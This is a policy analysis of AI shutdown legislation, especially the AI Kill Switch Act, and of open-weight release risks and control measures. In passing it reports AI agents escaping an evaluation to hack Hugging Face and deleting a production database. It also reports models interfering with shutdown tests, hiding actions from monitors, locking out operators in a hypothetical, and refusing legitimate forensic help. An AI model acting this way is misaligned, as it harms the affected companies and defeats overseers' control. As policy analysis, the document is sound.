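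Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should withstand fine-tuning better than training a model to refuse, because fine-tuning then has to teach the model something new. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered information about biological threats out of the text they used to train small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject. But they could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

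Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because models learn so much of it from ordinary code. There is also reason to doubt that the filtering for K3.1 Pro was thorough. Maier describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the differences in later training. If that's right, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text, and the filtering mainly deprived it of further practice.

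A developer has other options before release. It can hire experts to try to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, which tests an open-weight model better than sending requests to a hosted version. It can give the model to defenders first, so they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get the model. If the model proves too dangerous in testing, the developer can publish a weaker one or keep the weights private.

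Governments can also act at this stage. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that discover software vulnerabilities. Publishing weights online makes them available in every country, so the final rules could prevent Chinese developers from publishing some of their best models if they covered general models with these abilities.

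Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On its estimate, defenders have roughly half a year after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before an open-weight model matches it.

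The gap is wider for the hardest tasks. TechInformed reports that K3 couldn't take full control in any of 41 tests involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best comparison models succeeded in 20 of the 41, on average. But open-weight models are improving fast on hard tasks too. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. By the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was recovering from failed attempts and finishing attacks more consistently than earlier open-weight models.

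### What anyone can do after release

Deleting published weights from a hosting site makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies, which people can share directly with one another. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent removal requests to sites that carried copies, but the model had already spread.

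Cloud companies have more influence, because large models need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 needs about 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need 18. Few people have such equipment at home, so most users of a model this large go through a company that runs it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* mentions that the developer works with such companies as partners.

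In practice, those users run open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor their requests and close their accounts. But they can switch to another host, perhaps in another country, and states and wealthy criminal groups can buy their own chips. Small models don't need a data center, and they become more capable every year.

Developers can also release weights under a restrictive license, as Moonshot did with K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A license can influence an established company, which the developer can sue, but someone planning a cyberattack will ignore it.

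The remaining option is defense. Fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whichever model they use and wherever they run it. Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks basic measures would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Defense is less promising against biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to distribute than software updates.

### The case for models that nobody can switch off

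The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave many people a reason to want an open-weight model, which its developer can't switch off. A French hospital that used Claude Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington. If the hospital had run an open-weight model on its own servers, neither the developer nor a foreign government could have taken it away. The developer also couldn't have raised the price, retired the version the hospital had tested or made it refuse more questions.

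The same argument applies to people who distrust their own government. If every good model is hosted, a few companies and the governments with power over them can decide who uses AI and for what. A government could cut off journalists or an opposition party by pressing a company to close their accounts. It would have a much harder time finding every copy of a model that anyone can download.

Open weights also help defenders. Commercial American models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the break-in by OpenAI's agents. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company complained (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*, 2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Because it ran the model itself, it didn't have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company or worry that someone in China might cut off its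 access.

Companies that host models could deal with part of this problem by approving defenders in advance. In 2025, Anthropic already exempted organizations it had vetted from its weapons classifiers. But an organization that hasn't applied before an attack may not have time to do so during one, and a small hospital or town council may never apply. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open weights, saying that they let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

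Even some companies that sell only hosted models accept much of this. In July 2026, US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and many technology firms signed a letter defending open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never asked for one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He was right that a ban would be a poor security measure. Companies that obey the law, including those defending themselves against attacks, would lose access to the models, while everyone else could still use them.

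The disagreement is therefore mostly about the few models that might be too dangerous to publish, and who should decide. The argument for waiting is that a developer can always publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. But waiting is worse for users who want independence from hosted models, and it protects nobody if a rival has already published a model that can do the same things. Moonshot was in roughly that position with K3.1 Pro. The decision is much harder for the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability.

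## The AI Kill Switch Act and earlier rules on stopping AI

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most direct attempt so far to write the public's wish for an off switch into American law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Legislators in Europe and California had already written shutdown rules, but these were meant for other kinds of stopping.

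### A stop button in Europe and a shutdown duty in California

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the red button people imagine. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the person overseeing a system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. A system that controls a waterworks, for instance, should leave the valves in a safe position.

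The person who can press the stop button works for the organization that uses the system. If a bank employee halts a tool that screens loan applications, the model behind the tool keeps running for its other users. Article 93 separately lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

California nearly adopted a much broader duty in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, developers would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in writing when they would use the shutdown. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to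 shut down their customers' models too.

Some opponents, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared that programmers would stop building on open models if someone could switch those models off. Limiting shutdowns to copies under the developer's control largely addressed that fear, but it also meant that the bill didn't cover copies that had already spread.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must also explain how they would respond to an incident, but SB 53 does not require them to have a way to stop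 a model.

### September 2026 in Sacramento and Washington

After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) describes the order as asking experts to consider a shutoff, alongside independent audits. The order doesn't require one. The governor's office used stronger language when it announced the panel in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), with the words "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'" in the headline.

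Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on September 16 (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The objection shows only that one senator opposed the bill, though The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound like a decision by the whole chamber.

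Kennedy warned that a model could become "the Terminator" and said Congress was too lazy to pass anything more comprehensive. Paul replied that Congress needed more facts first, and asked whether every search engine or drug-prescription tool would need a shutdown switch. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports both arguments. Senators were also negotiating a "duty of care" bill, which would have let federal authorities seek court orders against dangerous models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by the end of the month.

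### Which companies the House bill covers

Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies only to companies that meet two thresholds. The AI system must have required computing power worth more than $100 million at the going price of cloud computing in the United States, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

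A threshold set in dollars allows more training as computing gets cheaper. If the price is $2 per chip per hour, for example, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for about seven months. If the price fell to $1, a developer could do twice as much training and stay under the threshold.

The revenue test could delay coverage of new models, depending on what "such technology" means in the bill. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so neither earned anything in 2025. If the phrase means a particular model, the bill wouldn't have covered either until 2027, by which time Anthropic had newer ones. If it means Claude as a whole, the bill would have covered both immediately. The sponsors can't have intended the narrower meaning, because they cited both models in their press release as a reason for the bill. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting all of a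 company's revenue.

The bill applies to model developers and also to firms that operate someone else's model or sell a system that incorporates one. It could cover Amazon's sale of Claude through Bedrock, and perhaps a search engine that earns enough from a built-in frontier model. Paul's question about search engines was an objection to Kennedy's bill, but it is somewhat relevant here too. It is much less relevant to the drug-prescription tool, which is unlikely to earn $500 million a year.

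These thresholds are a starting point, because the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security and how companies make model weights available. The 90-day deadline looks optimistic, since Congress told CISA in March 2022 to write rules on reporting cyberattacks and the agency still hadn't finished them at the end of 2025.

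### A switch in the title and a ladder in the text

The AI Kill Switch Act would add a section of law headed "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework", which uses the vocabulary that O'Brien and colleagues introduced in 2023. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the bill as requiring that developers can immediately power off their systems. This is a natural reading of the bill's title, but nothing in its text concerns electricity.

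| Measure | Status in the bill |
|---|---|
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Required ability |
| Cut off user access | Required ability |
| Stop inference | Required ability |
| Shut down the system | Required ability |
| Slow the system down, limit access or reduce its computing power | CISA must consider requiring it |
| Disable or restrict a capability | CISA must consider requiring it |
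| Suspend the system | CISA must consider requiring it |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | CISA must consider requiring it |

The milder measures are optional, because CISA could consider them and then leave them out of its rules. But the sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), includes slowing a system down among the abilities that developers would have to maintain. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) also writes that the government would restrict first and shut down "only when nothing less will do". The bill's text requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but it doesn't require officials to try a restriction first.

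The rules should give more weight to measures milder than a shutdown. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw two models because it had no restriction ready that would have satisfied the government. Being able to move hospitals and other users to a backup or an earlier version would also reduce the harm from a shutdown, and officials are less likely to hesitate to order one if they know fewer people will suffer.

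The bill does not define "shut down", but it lists stopping inference separately, so the two presumably differ. Shutting down might mean taking the weights out of memory on every machine, ending all internal use, or keeping the model off until someone approves a restart. The bill also sets no time limit for any of the four abilities. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, and these could arrive three months after the mandatory rules.

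Companies wouldn't have to test their shutdown procedure either, unless CISA added that to its rules. Testing matters more because a compliance clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose shutdown tool failed in an emergency because of a software bug could avoid a fine by repairing the tool the following week. The clause is sensible for a late report or a faulty log, but it shouldn't apply to the shutdown tool.

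### Incidents, orders and appeals

Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
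- loss of control

The bill defines loss of control more broadly than usual. The definition covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, even if they could stop it immediately. Lieu's op-ed mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. That incident might qualify, though no one lost control in the ordinary sense.

Two of the other categories don't require any harm. If one in a million of a provider's billion daily requests led a model to hide a shortcut from a monitor, the provider would have to send the government 1,000 reports a day. CISA would have trouble finding the serious cases among them.

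The main deadlines are as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company asks Homeland Security to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Homeland Security answers | 5 days after the request, with silence counting as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

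Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model weights and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report the order to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restore the model, but the weights could also be stolen.

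Fifteen days is a long time to allow for a report that might lead to an emergency order. OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to test agents on June 27. A report filed on the last permitted day would have reached the government on July 12, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A 24-hour deadline for urgent cases, like the one in SB 53, would fit the bill's purpose better.

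The appeal is quick but weak. A company would get an answer within a week of the order, or could treat the lack of one as a denial, whereas in June Anthropic had no formal way to appeal. But the petition goes to the same official who issued the order, the order stays in force during the appeal, and the court has no deadline. The order also doesn't expire on its own, as a temporary restraining order does.

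Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, which is less than even the lower fine. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from its model, or $100 million a day, could afford to keep the model running while paying the higher fine. The department would also have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining anyone. The provision that lets the Attorney General sue would probably be more useful against a determined company, because a judge can order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

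### Hosted, published and stolen models

For an established hosted model, the bill would work much as its sponsors describe. The developer can already close accounts and stop inference, and the government would have a procedure designed to make it do so. Homeland Security could name an account or a use instead of a nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June.

But the bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June order, because an order under the bill requires an incident that has already occurred. Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but on the public evidence nobody had died, no one had shown $100 million in damage, and the model hadn't escaped anyone's control. The words "credible risk" appear only in the passage about milder measures that CISA must consider, although Lieu describes the bill as covering a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". To act on a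 warning alone, officials would still have to rely on export law, which the bill doesn't change.

A customer's agent is another weak spot because its program runs on the customer's server, and very few customers would earn enough from it to be covered companies themselves.

Published weights mostly fall outside the bill. A developer that only posts a file may not be offering a service, and may earn little from it. A developer that also runs a popular hosted version would need to be able to stop that version, but it couldn't stop copies that others had downloaded. A strict official might decide that a company lacks the required ability if it can't shut down every copy. That reading would effectively bar covered companies from publishing their largest models. The clause about how companies make weights available would let CISA adopt that reading or grant an exception, but Congress should probably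 settle such an important question itself.

Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. In a CNBC interview described in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. The bill could still cover a large cloud company that sold access to an open-weight model, in which case the government could stop that service even if the model's developer was abroad.

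The bill would be even harder to apply to stolen weights. A thief running a copied model is unlikely to offer it openly, earn $500 million from it or obey a federal order. Theft by people isn't a covered incident, so the bill wouldn't require a company to report it. A model that obtained its own weights without permission would count as a loss of control, but the company still couldn't use its switch to stop a copy on someone else's server. The bill doesn't require companies to protect their weights. SB 1047 included such a requirement, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

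### Whether OpenAI's test agents would have counted

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. DW nevertheless wrote that the bill would let the government order a shutdown in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

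This exclusion makes sense because researchers design tests to provoke models into interfering with shutdown instructions, and models have done so. If each result counted as an incident, companies would overwhelm CISA with reports or run fewer tests.

On one reading, the exclusion covers the whole Hugging Face incident. The agents were working on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, which is a highly structured form of testing. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out another obstacle to applying the bill, which is that it covers only systems a company offers to others. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never offered to others.

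The opposite reading starts from the bill's definition of red-teaming, which must take place "in a controlled environment". Hugging Face's production servers were outside OpenAI's environment and control. Once the agents were running commands there, they were attacking a real company, whatever task they had started with. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The sponsors also meant the bill to apply, since they say in their press release that it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

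This second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but only red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that the term covers an evaluation that goes wrong. They would have an even easier case for the prototype, because the bill applies to a company only through systems it offers to others. A court might therefore treat the same break-in as an incident for a few dozen of the agents but not for the several hundred others.

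The dates help explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The incident is a better explanation for the attention the bill received in July than for its wording.

Congress could fix this by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion for models that deceive their developers, which applies only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not an escape. Even with better wording, the abilities the bill requires wouldn't have changed much in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents, but an earlier report to the government might have made a difference.

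### The sponsors' and supporters' case

Lieu argues that the government had to improvise in June with a trade law that wasn't written for AI emergencies, set no thresholds, and offered no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. This is the best argument for the bill because it is about legal authority and doesn't depend on whether companies already have the technical means to shut down their systems.

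His comparison with other products is also mostly sound. The government can order recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, and manufacturers build emergency stops into factories and subways. Withdrawing a hosted model is easier than recalling a car because customers don't have to return anything. The comparison fails for published weights because people who have downloaded them can keep and copy them.

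Supporters also stress that companies have no legal duty to keep the ability to stop their models. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI calls this a gap. Every leading company that sells a hosted model can stop it today, so Lieu's claim that too many AI systems have "a gas pedal and no brake" overstates the problem for those models, as Anthropic's five-hour shutdown showed. But a company could lose the ability by accident as its products and cloud contracts multiplied, or let it lapse to save money. A law would make someone responsible for maintaining it.

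Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks developers that can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers and be able to sell into riskier markets. He may be right, but then companies would have a reason to build such controls without a law. Even so, one of Anthropic's co-founders told the BBC in September that kill switches might have to become mandatory, according to RTL Today's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026).

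The press release also cites the AI Policy Institute's 86% figure as support for "this exact kind" of shutdown capability. The poll item was too vague to show support for any specific kind, and respondents agreed with a "guaranteed" switch, which the bill doesn't offer because it has no control over copied weights.

Supporters disagree about whether the bill goes far enough. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI calls it a step in the right direction but says more work is needed on superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes a switch that would let governments "pull the plug" on several companies at once, and perhaps an international version. The House bill works company by company, so if one dangerous technique worked on every leading model, Homeland Security would have to find a covered incident at each firm.

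### Attacks on the switch and abuse of it

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner that a mandatory switch would create new risks for infrastructure that the economy depends on. Their article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a scenario in which an AI has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. They think lawmakers should concentrate on the long-standing problems of testing, security by design and resilience in automated systems.

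If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a model, someone who can trigger its shutdown can disrupt all of them without breaking into any. An intruder might take over the shutdown tool of the company that runs the model, or send the company a forged order. Forged requests fooled Apple and Meta in 2021, when they gave customer data to hackers posing as police officers making emergency requests.

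Under the bill, the government would send a shutdown order to the company rather than switch off the AI itself. The company's staff would carry out the order with tools that mostly exist already, so the mandate adds less risk than a remote switch in every chip would. Before acting on an order, companies can call the department back on a known number and require two employees to approve the shutdown. Both precautions take some minutes, but that delay is reasonable to avoid a false shutdown of a service that hospitals use.

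Bambauer and Nguyen's example of locked-out operators is a better argument for a backup than against a switch. If an AI can change the passwords on its servers, its developer needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on those passwords, such as staff who can reach the machines. CISA could require this, but the bill doesn't make it do so. Their alternatives are also worth having, and a country can have both better testing and a procedure for when testing fails.

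Another fear is that officials would abuse the power. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Under the Act, an order requires a covered incident, must be proportionate, and can be reviewed by a court. But the definitions are so broad that a large company might have a qualifying incident almost every day, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company for its politics could wait for the next one. This worry is plausible because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

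The requirement that companies be able to suspend accounts raises a similar concern about users. It covers any user whom the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, of breaking the law, or of violating the company's terms of service, which can forbid ordinary activities. The bill doesn't empower the Secretary to order a suspension without an incident, but a company that depends on government goodwill may suspend a user at the Secretary's request anyway. Removing the words about terms of service would do little harm, because companies already enforce their own terms.

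Others object that a switch is the wrong priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN that a kill switch won't hold up in the long run, The News International reports. Bill Gates called a kill switch insufficient and said the more immediate concern was people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). Neither remark is a reason to go without a switch now, but Gates's point shows a limitation of the bill, because most of the incidents it covers involve a model that misbehaves. If a model did what a criminal asked, Homeland Security could issue an order only after the model caused deaths or damage on a very large scale.

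### Who decides, on what and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers who want kill switches haven't settled who would use one, what it would stop or which situations would justify it. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* similarly describes experts considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

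Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security gives the order, acting through CISA after consulting two other officials, and the company carries it out. One could object to this choice because the Secretary is a political appointee and CISA has more experience with network security than with AI models. The bill also doesn't require advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests leading models, but it does make one official accountable.

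It is much less clear what an order would cover. "Such technology" could mean one version of a model, a family of models or everything the company has built on them. The choice could affect how hard an order is to carry out and what else it shuts down. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it missed a version and took six more days to find it. An order that covered every derivative might also shut down harmless products that share the same base.

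The bill's criteria for when an order can be issued are both too broad and too narrow. A trivial act of concealment could justify an order, provided the response was proportionate, but strong evidence of a coming disaster could not. Klaassen and Frazier's criticism is therefore fair on this point, though more precise definitions would address most of it. Congress could require serious harm, or a credible and imminent risk of it, for any order that affects all of a model's users.

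The most persuasive reply to both groups of critics is that the government already shuts down models, under fewer rules than the bill would impose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the country has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A critic who fears abuse should prefer an order that Congress and a court can examine to a private letter with no appeal. But the bill would leave the existing powers in place, so officials could avoid its safeguards by going back to export controls unless Congress limited those too.

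Deciding in advance also matters inside a company. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for firms that use AI, recommends a written plan covering who may stop a system, when they should stop it, what replaces it and how to bring it back. SB 1047 would have made developers write down their conditions for a shutdown. The House bill has no equivalent, although this might be the easiest requirement to add. According to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on September 2 that it was building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. A company that automates the decision has to write down the conditions whether or not the law requires it.

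### Where the bill stands

The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 30, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. That leaves very little time for the bill to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Trump said in April that there should be a kill switch, but he has since called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

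Lieu will have more influence next year. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House, and he expects Democratic control to bring more hearings and votes on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that on December 1 Lieu said he would release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. That bill would set federal standards that states could strengthen. Lieu also said that Congress should set broad principles and leave the details to agencies, because requirements written into law may need revisiting as the technology changes. This view helps explain why his kill switch bill leaves so much to CISA.

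A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats the states differently. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Those three subjects don't include shutdown, so California could probably still adopt a shutoff rule under either the bill or the outline.

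Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. If H.R. 9917 hasn't passed by January 3, Lieu will have to reintroduce it, which would give him a chance to fix the exclusion for testing.

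## Which controls are demanded and which are neglected

The AI Kill Switch Act would do little for several of the controls that mattered most in 2025 and 2026. It has no rules on sandboxes or on protecting model weights, and it lets officials decide whether to require backup plans. Other laws fill some of these gaps and companies voluntarily fill others, but a few controls have almost no advocates.

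### Laws on security and incident reporting

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on both subjects. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the law. The Commission could start enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), two weeks after OpenAI began shutting down its test agents.

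A developer that signs the Code chooses a "Security Goal", which states what kinds of attackers its protections should withstand. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some of the measures that follow from the goal, including protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. The developer also has to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. These rules probably help people outside Europe too, since the weights a developer secures for European regulators are the same ones it uses elsewhere.

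BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the deadline for reporting an incident at two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and at five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two states require identical safety frameworks from large developers. A framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. A developer can publish a weak framework, but California can fine the developer up to $1 million for failing to follow it.

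New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the clock had started with OpenAI's security alert on June 27, a 72-hour deadline would have expired 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the activity behind that alert might not have counted as an incident. Under California's definition, even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, which may not happen until months after the theft.

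The final RAISE Act is weaker than the original proposal. It has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating the development of frontier AI models* adds that a new state office can accept federal rules in place of New York's own incident reporting.

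There are few federal AI rules so far. President Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey would have barred states from regulating AI.

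Congress has bills on several controls but has passed none of them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill closest to sandboxing, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on deploying agents safely. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 3, 2026. The progressive news site Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

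### Nine controls compared

The table shows where each control stood in early December 2026.

| Control | Public demand measured | Binding law | Use in practice | What the cases showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access revocation | 86% for an off switch of some kind | US export orders; EU power to restrict or withdraw a model | Routine at large providers | It took two Claude models offline in five hours |
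| Identity checks | No known poll | No general duty | Patchy, with approved lists for the most dangerous models | Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so Americans lost access too |
| Misuse monitoring | No known poll | General EU duty to reduce severe risks | Routine for hosted models, impossible for private copies | It found the 2025 spies after some intrusions had succeeded |
| Monitoring of internal use | No known poll | Disclosure in California, and in New York from January | OpenAI expanded it after July 2026 | OpenAI didn't monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in |
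| Sandboxing | No known poll | No specific rule | Common, but quality varies | It failed, or staff set it up wrongly, at several companies |
| Weight security | 70% for cybersecurity requirements | EU duty; disclosure in California, and in New York from January | Strong against criminals, weaker against determined states | Meta couldn't recall LLaMA after it leaked |
| Release decisions | 71% for safety tests; 80% for a federal power to block | EU risk report or an equivalent; state transparency reports | Developers mostly decide for themselves | Moonshot removed only part of its model's hacking ability |
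| Fallback planning | No known poll | EU rules for banks; little elsewhere | Varies by customer | Most users had a substitute in June, but some security teams didn't |
| Chip controls | 64% for export controls | Export rules, but no duty to build in a switch | Export licensing and optional location software | No case depended on a switch in a chip |

The demand column depends as much on what pollsters asked as on what people want. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* summarizes polls about general regulation, testing, pauses, deepfakes, children's safety and state laws. None of the questions it describes is about confining agents, monitoring accounts or planning for a shutdown. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, compiled the list to argue for a crackdown, so it may have left out polls on dry subjects. But the AI Policy Institute's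 long questionnaire didn't cover these controls either.

A 2022 EU regulation on digital resilience, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology. It would cover a bank that depended on a hosted model for an important function, but a hospital in the same position has no equally specific duty.

### Which of them are neglected

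A control is neglected if there is strong evidence that people need it but law, money and polling all give it little support. The evidence is strong if, in at least one case, the control would probably have prevented serious harm or made a much broader measure unnecessary.

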